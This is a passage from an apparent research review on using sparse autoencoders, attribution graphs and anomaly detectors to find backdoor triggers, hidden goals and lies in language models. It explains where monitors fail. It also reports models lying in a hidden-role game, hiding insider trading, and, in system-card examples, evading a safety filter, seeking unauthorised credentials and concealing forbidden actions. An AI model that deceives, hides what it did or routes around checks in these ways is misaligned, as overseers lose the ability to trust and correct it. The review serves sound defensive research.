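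The feature must also respond to little else. If a trigger shares a feature with a more common meaning that activates it more strongly, the trigger would drop off the list even if the corpus contained it many times. This could happen to Michael Jordan's name with the "synergy" feature.

The SAE's dictionary may also have no feature for the trigger. If the trigger never appears in the SAE's training text, learning a feature for it doesn't reduce the training loss, and if it appears once in ten million contexts, the reduction is tiny. The model's response to the trigger will then end up in the reconstruction error or spread over features with unrelated labels. Using a larger corpus to label the features wouldn't help, because the dictionary would still have no feature for the trigger.

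### Rare features and their effects

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, found some evidence against ignoring features because they rarely fire. Across 20 SAEs of four types, they compared how often each feature fires with whether it counts as causal, meaning that its attribution score (activation times gradient, ignoring sign and averaged over the corpus) passed a threshold. In standard ReLU SAEs and two variants, gated and p_anneal, the correlation between firing rate and causal status ran from −0.70 to −0.10, so rarely firing features were more likely to be causal. In TopK SAEs, however, the correlation was +0.74.

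Sarkar and Deka attribute the exception to the fact that a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature therefore has to be strong to fire at all, so features that fire often tend to have large activations, which raise the attribution score. This explains the positive correlation but not the negative ones. Those may occur because features in the other SAE types can fire weakly on many tokens, which raises their firing rate but adds little to their effect.

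The negative correlations are more striking because averaging lowers the scores of rare features. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens needs ten times the effect per firing to match the score of one that fires on 1%. However, Sarkar and Deka did not set out to show this pattern. They had predicted an overall correlation above 0.70 and got 0.24.

"Rare" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for a backdoor. The study's usual corpus was 200 passages of at most 512 tokens, about 100,000 tokens in all, so a trigger that appears in one context in ten million would almost certainly be missing from it. The study also tested its ranking on 56 features that earlier research had found a small model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. On prompts written for that task, the top 5% of features by attribution score included 55 of the 56. On generic text, the ranking recovered only 4% of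 them. Since grammar features can drop out of a causal ranking when the prompts don't require them, features for a secret phrase certainly can too.

### A backdoor with a known trigger

To study how a trigger works inside a model, researchers need to know what the trigger is. The Gaperon models, a family trained mainly on English and French, have harmless backdoors that their makers planted during pretraining. After an English text, the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

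Two earlier studies traced how language-switching triggers work inside models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers, and that some of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary French and German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather information about the trigger phrase at its last token, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the final layer converts it into French. Simple classifiers trained to recognise a text's language still label the model's internal state as English through the middle and later layers. A monitor based on the model's usual representation of French would therefore have missed the switch until close to the final layer.

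Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, then trained SAEs on the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, at the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, to which both add their results. To find trigger features, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The translation requests matter because a feature that also fires on them may just represent French. The team scored each feature by F1, which rises as the feature catches more triggered prompts and raises fewer false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

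They also tested control in two ways. They steered 100 trigger-free prompts with each of the ten best detectors and counted how many switched language, and they ablated those detectors together on triggered prompts and measured how far the switching rate fell. These are the best results for each site at layer 15 of the larger model, using SAEs whose training text contained extra triggered examples:

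| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Trigger-free prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Running state | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Running state | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

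Every site has a perfect detector, but only interventions on the running state give any control. The figures in a row can come from different SAEs, so it helps to check individual SAEs. In one SAE on the running state, the best detector scored 0.999, steering switched 89% of prompts to French, and ablation cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In one SAE on the attention output, the best detector scored 1.00, but steering switched only 1% of prompts to French and ablation left the French rate at 100%. This is probably because a layer's attention output is only one contribution to the running state, which already holds the trigger's signal from earlier layers.

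A corpus-wide summary of that attention feature would be correct, since its strongest examples would all contain the trigger and the label "French trigger phrase" would predict its activations perfectly. But deleting the feature and assuming the backdoor is gone would be a mistake.

Such a label could also be too narrow. In the SAE that gave the best French results, one feature was the top detector for both the French and the German trigger. At a strict cut-off, the larger model had shared detectors for the two triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison, and the smaller model had none. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism that one defence could target. The French and German triggers are a favourable case for that hypothesis because the same team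 planted both in the same way.

#### Attribution without control

At the last layer, the attribution and ablation results conflicted. Three features there passed the team's loose threshold for trigger features. Gradient attribution ranked them among the 20 most important features on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But steering with them never switched more than 3% of prompts, and ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it.

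Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. Consistent with this, the tokens that the best detector of the three promotes most are mostly common French words. The two tests also measure different things. Attribution estimated each feature's effect on a set of French and English logits at one position, while the ablation test measured the language of a continuation of up to 64 tokens. The features could therefore add to the French logits without being needed to keep the text in French. Someone who traced a triggered prompt and stopped at the largest attributions would have found only effects of the switch to French, not its cause.

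#### What happens without the trigger in the SAE's training text

The amount of triggered text in an SAE's training data made a large difference. Among SAEs of the main type at layer 15, the median score for the best French detector was only 0.32 when triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the data, but 1.00 when they made up about 1%. Even 0.02% is 2,000 times the rate of one in ten million.

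The team also trained SAEs on text with no triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger phrase. At layer 15, the best detectors still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and certain features in the running state could steer 91% of prompts into French and 93% into German. But when the team replaced the state with its reconstruction from the SAEs that steered best, without removing any features, switching on triggered prompts fell to 16% for French and 0% for German. These SAEs had learned the languages but lost the trigger's signal. In an attribution graph built on them, much of that signal would be in the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

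Missing triggers in the training data can't be the whole explanation, since a few SAEs trained with extra triggered text failed the same reconstruction test. At layer 26, SAEs trained without triggers did preserve the switch to French. Ablating their features cut the French rate from 75% to 39%, although their best French detector scored only 0.17.

The 93% for German also casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that steering into German mostly failed because German made up under 1% of the models' training data. A single feature from an SAE trained without triggers easily steered output into German. It seems more likely that the other SAEs had separate features for the trigger and for German, and that ranking by trigger detection selected the trigger features.

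The detection scores for these SAEs don't show that an auditor could find the backdoor without knowing the trigger phrase, because the team found the detectors by comparing triggered prompts with controls. The study's other limits are its small test sets, its harmless target behaviour and its reliance on the best result from each group of SAEs. A backdoor that changes the content of answers may use other layers or sites.

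### Comparing an explanation with trusted ones

Once a model is in use, the trigger may arrive on its own. The task is then to notice that something unusual happened on that input. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which the Alignment Research Center published in 2022, set out one way to do this. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model has worked out but may not report.)

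In ARC's example, a model predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to still be there. If a thief plans to swap in a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. ARC proposes finding the explanation for the prediction over a trusted set of cases, then checking whether that explanation still applies in each new case. This combines the two kinds of account by using explanations gathered over many inputs to judge the explanation of a single input.

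Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag a text that the model handles in a new way, even if the text looks harmless. It should pass a strange text that the model handles in the usual way. People don't need to understand the explanation of the model's usual behavior, as long as a computer can tell whether it still holds. The main gap in 2022 was that ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" for such a test to use.

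ARC proposed backdoors as a test case and separated two tasks for the defender: recognising a triggered input when given one, and discovering from the model alone whether it contains a backdoor. ARC expected the first to be far easier.

#### Tests on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models with a mild form of hidden condition. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case,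 so guessing gives 0.5.

The best detectors that used only trusted data averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector worked on every model and task. On Llama, detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks but only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned the faulty rule there too.

One detector counted the SAE features that fired on a new input but had never fired on the trusted ones, which is about the simplest way to compare a single-input explanation with a corpus. It averaged 0.74 on Llama, and its results across tasks and layers were almost identical to those of a plain distance between activations (a correlation of 0.99). Detectors based on attribution, which is closer to ARC's idea, correlated less with that distance (0.60). They were somewhat worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where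 the activation-based detectors did not. Combining the two kinds of detector in a simple way brought no improvement.

#### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without looking at activations. If two inputs rely on the same part of a network, small changes to the network's weights should help or harm its performance on both together. If an image classifier recognises one aeroplane by its wings and another by a planted checkerboard pattern, the same changes should affect its performance on the two images differently.

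The method samples many slightly altered sets of weights $w$ and computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat{y};w)\bigr)$$

where $\ell(z_i;w)$ is the loss on trusted example $z_i$, and $\ell(x,\hat{y};w)$ is the loss on the new input $x$, with the original model's own output $\hat{y}$ as the right answer. A low score means that the trusted examples can't account for the output.

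On a copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" sleeper agent, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 in a 2-billion-parameter model and at least 0.987 in an 8-billion-parameter one. On a backdoor that responds to any user whose biography suggests a software engineer, its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors. It scored 1.00 on a model deliberately trained to make triggered and normal activations look alike. These tests counted only inputs on which the backdoor worked as intended. The method takes far more computation than reading activations, and it needs examples on which the defender trusts how the model reaches its answer as well as the answer itself.

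In image models, the method weakened as triggers became rarer in the training data. The rating scale gives 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect defence. The best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images carried the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. The strongest rival averaged 0.59 at 0.1%.

AUROC also doesn't show how the rarity of triggers affects a detector in practice, because it doesn't depend on how many inputs contain the trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention setting the alarm so that 5% of trusted inputs set it off. If one input in ten million contains the trigger, there would be about 500,000 false alarms for each real one. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still give about 100. The team suggests using a monitor that needs little compute to pick out candidates, then confirming them with the method that needs more. A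 person could then trace the few inputs that both flag.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

The harder task is to find the trigger before anyone uses it. Three recent approaches each start from a different piece of knowledge.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor can guess the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. In their simplest method, they take harmless prompts and calculate which changes to the model's internal state would make the bad response more likely. They then rank SAE features by how well the features match those changes, and read the labels. This is a single-input explanation run in reverse, from an output the model didn't give to the features that could have caused it.

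For a model that refused any request about fruit, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The first attempt found features for snow, and when the team switched to prompts about snow, the method found features for fruit. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that a model built by another researcher responded to astrology combined with prophetic language.

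The methods then failed on two more realistic problems. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the team found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. In an ordinary model, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover Mars. Only one of three layers had a related feature in its top ten, which was for Martian minerals. The same list included unrelated features for punishment and clothing. A more elaborate method found directions that produced the right response but matched no relevant label. A direction that can cause an output may not be the one that normally causes it, as the dispute over patching also showed.

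Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can find a trigger without a guess about the backdoored behaviour. It relies on the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests each one as a possible trigger. When a string is a real trigger, the rest of the prompt attends to it only weakly, and the output becomes both more predictable and very different from usual. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner had no false positives on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models trained to write insecure code.

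Partial triggers often work too, which raises the odds that a corpus contains a triggering input. In a very small Gemma model, a single token of the "DEPLOYMENT" marker set off the backdoor about half the time, and in at least one case a lone vertical bar was enough. Vertical bars are common in ordinary text, so triggering inputs for that model are far more common than the full phrase. Llama 3.1 8B models also responded often, especially to three or more of the marker's tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive, and there was no clear pattern by model size.

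Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the rarity of triggers to detect backdoors. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads those where the two differ most.

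The difference extends to prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model had a backdoor for users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter differed from the average by 6.1 standard deviations, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series differed by 2.7. If the exact trigger occurs once in ten million prompts but some question about Harry Potter occurs once in ten thousand, a corpus of a million prompts will contain about 100 useful clues. The team had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the test somewhat easier.

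The method ranks prompts, but a person still has to interpret the ranking, and the results varied. For a copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" agent, the ranking scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones averaged 0.17. The method also can't find behaviour that has no narrow condition, such as a hidden goal that affects ordinary answers, because the copy would learn that along with everything else. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that failing to find a backdoor this way doesn't prove there isn't one.

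An arbitrary string has no related topics that could reveal it, so the memory-based scanner is the better choice for such triggers. The scanner is weaker when the model hasn't memorised its training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only faint traces of memorisation when they tried it on their own backdoor. Neither method is likely to find an arbitrary string that the model hasn't memorised and that works only when it appears in full.

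## Which account can support which safety claim

An auditor looking for a backdoor may never see the input that triggers it. Researchers studying lying can have both the prompt and the lie, so they can check whether a feature labelled "deception" activates. If it does, they could monitor that feature in a deployed model and flag possible lies. In the best-known test of this idea, the features mostly did not activate.

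### Lies without "deception" features

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The model reads an invented record of five rounds, then joins the sixth as the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players have nominated it for president, and it wins immediately if elected. Two of them ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon offenders. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

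All 38 models lied at least once, in between 2 and 30 trials each. Grok 3 lied least, in 2 of 10 trials. Changing the factions to Snails and Slugs didn't stop the lying, so it doesn't depend on the political theme.

The team then searched the labels of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, using words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Only feature 5665, whose label concerns secrecy, fired reliably during the lies. Four others were dormant in most of them: those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". These four were also dormant on selected lies from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager. The paper doesn't report how often each feature fired.

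In a further test, the team steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). Turning down deception features one at a time never produced an honest answer. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. In a few odd exceptions, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text barely coherent, and amplifying "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions in the style of a public apology.

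The failure to stop the lies adds less evidence than it seems to, because turning off a feature that is silent during a lie changes nothing. Turning off a banana feature does have an effect, presumably because the feature is active just when the model is about to mention bananas. The two tests also used different models, so they don't show that any one feature was both silent and useless for steering.

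In another part of the study, the team gave a Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and compared the SAE activations for answers that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed visible clusters, but the features that separated them best included "quantity fields in structured data" and "financial trading transactions", which suit any text that places an order. Comparing trading with refusing is also different from comparing deception with honesty, because someone can trade illegally and admit it.

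### Why the features might stay silent

The labels may be wrong. Most passages about deception report it or tell stories about it, so a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might respond to those passages and not to a speaker who is lying. This is easy to check in the game, because its rules discuss lying at length. If the feature fires on the rules but not on the model's speech, it detects deception as a topic.

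Alternatively, the SAE may lack the right feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues' first dictionary for Gemma 2 had only about 16,000 features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie detectors trained on the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B with detectors trained on SAE features from the same layer. The SAE versions did about as well or slightly worse, which is some evidence that the SAE for that model kept information about lying. But a trained detector can combine thousands of features, so it can work even if no single feature tracks lying.

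The model may also lie without using a general concept of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching, without representing the concept of a discovered attack. They expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms of this sort. In the game, "I am a Liberal" might come from whatever the model has learned about how people play hidden roles.

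### What counts as a lie

It may even have been correct that the features did not activate. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

Much deceptive behaviour is simpler than a poker player's bluff. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog than to the poker player. To tell learned behaviour like this from bluffing, researchers have to change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

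Role-play makes it harder to label a false statement as deception. In one test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who assures the president that a facility is secure when it isn't. The model added descriptions of the guard's posture and voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to send prompts like those in the test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about the stock-trading scenario, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The doubt is stronger for the party game used by DeLeeuw and colleagues, in which players are meant to bluff. They accept that their instruction to play ruthlessly rules out any claim about spontaneous deception.

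Apparent lies can also be statements the model believes, or wrong answers it openly says are deliberate. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, so it may have believed "I am Qwen" in that context. When Gemma 3 was told that a correct answer would help someone build a weapon, it often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so deliberately.

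At least some models in the game knew that their statements were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that claiming to be a Liberal was the safest approach because nobody could check. Smith and colleagues agree that such explicit plans usually settle how to label a case. But this plan came from Gemini, and the features that did not fire were in Gemma 2. Their failure to fire is good evidence against the claim that "this feature fires whenever a model says something false to win a game", but much weaker evidence about strategic deception.

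Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) got a very different result in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, using features they found by tracing. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and had a user ask for it. They then followed attribution graphs from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" towards the output, and kept 112 features that could flip the reply when steered. Suppressing the ten that appeared most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying the same ten made the model withhold the word in 21% of cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it.

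Lim and colleagues use "deception" to mean keeping a secret on instruction, which need not involve saying anything false. Suppressing a "secrets/confidentiality" feature may simply make the model lose track of the instruction. Their main control also favours the chosen features, because they changed each feature by five times its own activation. Steering a feature that was off therefore did nothing, and the random controls were off more often. A fairer comparison used pairs of features from the top ten. Suppressing "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" together ended the secrecy in 100% of cases, against an average of 45.8% for the other pairs.

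The two studies don't contradict each other. The one feature that fired reliably in the game was also about secrecy, and neither study tested whether a feature found on secret words would fire on a bluff.

### Refusals

For refusals, the corpus-wide and single-input accounts agree. Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, ranked features by their average influence, and found several dozen that were consistently influential when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. These features also have strong connections in the global weights, which are the corpus-wide account here.

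In both accounts, features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, which activate refusal features. The features for particular dangers fire mostly on ordinary text, while the harmful-request features fire mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful.

The graphs and the global weights come from the same transcoder, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. If the transcoder's dictionary misrepresented the model, both could be wrong in the same way. But a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to recur across 200 prompts, so the agreement is good evidence that these features usually take part in refusals.

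The "harmful request" features will not necessarily fire on every harmful request. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before it stopped. The graph showed that it had produced the letters separately without combining them into the concept. Even after it had written the word, the two most relevant features reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activations on a direct request. When the team strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the "harmful request" features came on and the model could refuse immediately, so it had a refusal mechanism that the disguised request hadn't activated.

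### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, so that researchers could practise auditing it. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents about a study of these biases, and it learned to act on some of the biases. Training also penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its goal when asked.

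Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder for this model on pretraining text and the invented documents, without any dialogues. One feature fired almost only on passages about the invented study or its biases, so "reward-model biases" would be an accurate label for that corpus. Yet it also fired on all 100 short questions that the team laid out as a conversation with an assistant. When the team presented the same questions without that layout, it fired on just one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. (Poems were the subject of one of the biases.)

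A reader of the feature's examples would not have guessed that it was active in every conversation. The graphs and interventions showed that it mattered in those conversations. One of the model's biases was to tell people to call 9-1-1 when the subject was law. After a list of law schools, 42% of the model's sampled endings did this, and 56% told the user to vote, another of the biases. Suppressing the bias features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

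This is a strong case for using both accounts, since the feature's name came from the corpus and the single-input tests showed what the feature did in a conversation. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would find such a goal unaided, because the team already knew what the model had learned.

### Both kinds of evidence in a system card

AI companies now use these methods before releasing models. Anthropic used both attribution graphs and SAE features to examine particular behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's February 2026 system card. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has more detail on how Anthropic monitored features during training. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and used them to select features. Anthropic then flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation was in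 the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

Some alarms came from text that only mentioned a concept or from fiction about it, and Anthropic filtered these out. That supports the idea that "deception" features partly detect a topic. But related features also fired during real misconduct. An early version of the model used a forbidden workaround to edit files and set the evidence to delete itself. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment fired at the time, although the model gave an innocent reason in a code comment. The model was far more capable than Gemma 2, and Anthropic chose its features using contrasting examples as well as individual transcripts. Either difference might explain why these features fired and those in the game did not.

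Even an accurate feature label doesn't show the model's motive. In another transcript, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned to have the user add it instead. Features for secrecy and policy violation fired, but a second method, which turns activations into short descriptions, suggested that the model regarded the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

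### "This output had this cause"

A corpus-wide summary can suggest what caused an output, but only evidence from the input that produced the output can support a claim about its cause. An attribution graph narrows the search for that cause, but because of the faults described earlier, an ablation in the full model should follow.

An ablation can give opposite results depending on whether attention is held fixed. When Haiku stopped itself in the bomb example, it began a new sentence with "However". Lindsey and colleagues turned off the features for new sentences while holding attention fixed, and the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let attention change, it went on complying. The first test suggests that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, but the second, which is closer to what the model would really do, suggests that the refusal itself depends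 on them.

A feature can also contribute to an answer without being its main cause. The hidden-goal model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, because recipes with chocolate were another of the biases. The bias features supported this answer, but more of the support came from features for ordinary cooking, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. Negative steering of the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the hidden goal had some influence on it. But negative steering can push a feature below zero, so this result doesn't prove that the answer would have changed if the features had merely been off.

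### "This feature always has this effect"

A single-input explanation can refute this claim by providing one good counterexample, but neither it nor an average effect can establish the claim. Researchers can support a narrower claim by ablating the feature on many inputs of a stated kind and reporting how often the effect has the expected sign. If they test 300 random inputs of that kind and find no exception, they can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of such inputs, by the same arithmetic as for unseen triggers.

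The claim also has to state the range of steering strengths it covers. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strongly amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature made it stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model never considered looking for credentials and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct, while stronger amplification reduced it.

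Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and the fact that it is bad. A small amount of it evokes the action, and a large amount triggers a refusal. Someone who tested only one strength could have concluded either that the feature causes misconduct or that it prevents it. Such a result may also stop being true, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed as training continued.

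### "Monitoring this feature will catch this behaviour"

A monitor can detect a behaviour without identifying its cause. For example, a feature that is only a side effect of lying could still detect lying very well. Showing that a monitor works requires measuring how often the feature misses the behaviour and how often it gives false alarms, and a good label score can't replace those measurements. They require many labelled examples of the behaviour and of similar harmless behaviour.

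The examples also have to be of the kind that the safety claim covers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies that models told unprompted. A score of 0.5 means guessing.

A combined score would hide this problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, or 9%. Suppose a detector scores 0.98 on instructed lies and 0.61 on spontaneous ones, against the same honest answers. Its combined score is

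$$0.91 \times 0.98 + 0.09 \times 0.61 \approx 0.95$$

which looks excellent, although it is close to guessing on the lies that matter most for safety.

A feature can also be useless as an alarm because it is always active. The bias feature in the hidden-goal model fired in every test conversation, so it would miss no distorted answers but couldn't distinguish them from the rest. Monitoring many features can also produce too many false alarms. If each of 50 independent features flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts will set off at least one alarm, which is why Anthropic's filtering matters. Reviewing the flagged transcripts shows how many alarms were justified, but someone also has to check a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many problems the monitor missed.

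### "The model has no such mechanism"

An inactive feature or an empty attribution graph falls far short of showing that a model lacks a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the others or the transcoder had missed them.

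The value of finding nothing depends on how often the method finds a mechanism that is really there. Call that rate $s$, and let $p$ be the probability of the mechanism before the search. If the method never gives false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $s = 25\%$, the probability falls only to 16%. With $s = 90\%$, it falls to about 2%. Researchers can estimate $s$ by planting mechanisms in models and asking auditors who don't know about them to look for them. The hidden-goal model is useful for such tests, provided the auditors don't know the goal.

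One of Anthropic's inferences relies on features not firing in this way. Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. It then used the answer and hid the fact. No worrying features had fired while it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information did fire later in the same transcript, so the SAE could represent such things in that setting, which makes their earlier absence more informative than the absence of features in the party game. But a plan to look at the records might have used other features, so the evidence supports at most the claim that the search was probably an accident.

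Even if a perfect search found no general deception feature, that wouldn't prove that a model can't deceive. If the model works like Smith and colleagues' chess program, it could deceive without one. Researchers can usually defend only a limited claim, such as "a method that found 18 of 20 planted mechanisms of this kind found none here".

### How to resolve a conflict

When a feature's label and its behaviour on one input disagree, researchers can take these steps:

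1. Check that both accounts concern the same feature, model, position in the text and output.
2. Ablate the feature on the disputed input.
3. Repeat the ablation on similar inputs and on random inputs where the feature is active.
4. Split the corpus by whatever context seems to matter, and compare the parts.
5. Rewrite the description and test it on new inputs.

The evidence from silent deception features is weak. DeLeeuw and colleagues recorded the silence in Gemma 2 while it processed the stock trader's lies, which GPT-4 had generated, and they did the steering in Llama. A better test would use one model and only its own lies, and would measure feature activity beyond the words of the lie. Lindsey and colleagues often saw "harmful request" features fire on the line break after a user's message, and a feature for an intended lie might also fire there.

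Since the deception features were already inactive, the useful experiment is to trace what made the model output "Liberal" instead of "Fascist" and ablate the features that were active, starting with feature 5665.

For similar inputs, the researchers could vary the model's role and its answer separately. A Fascist who claims to be a Liberal is lying, while a Liberal who makes the same claim and a Fascist who confesses are both honest. Grok 3's low rate of lying suggests that some models would produce such confessions. A feature that tracks the role will fire on both Fascists, and one that tracks the words will fire on both players who claim to be Liberals. Only a feature for lying should fire on the lying Fascist alone. On random passages where the "deception and betrayal" feature is active, ablating it would show whether it does anything beyond marking the topic.

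The obvious way to split the corpus is between text about deception and text in which the speaker is deceiving someone. Conversations with an assistant should be a separate group, since the hidden-goal model's feature behaved so differently there. If the feature fires on, say, 60% of passages that report a betrayal and 1% of passages in which the speaker lies, its label should become "reports of betrayal". To test the new label, the researchers would write down their predictions for material they haven't used, such as news stories, negotiations and a different game.

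A new label would settle what this feature responds to, but not how the model represents its own lies. For that, the researchers could train classifiers to separate the lies from the honest answers, again varying role and wording separately:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| A single feature with some other label separates them, in new games too | The search by label picked the wrong features |
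| No single feature works, but a classifier using all the SAE features does | The distinction is spread over many features |
| Only a classifier using the model's full activations works | The SAE has lost the distinction |
| Classifiers work in one game and fail in others | The model has no general deception concept that it uses in these lies |
| Nothing works even in one game | The layer doesn't hold the distinction in a form the classifiers can read, or the model doesn't treat the bluff as a lie |

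For now, bad labels seem the most likely explanation for the silence in Gemma 2. Anthropic's false alarms suggest that such features often respond to deception as a topic, and the results in *Beyond Liars' Bench* make a complete loss in the SAE less likely. But the poor scores on spontaneous lies point towards the fourth row. If that row is right, better labels won't be enough, and a monitor will need separate tests for each kind of lie it is supposed to catch.
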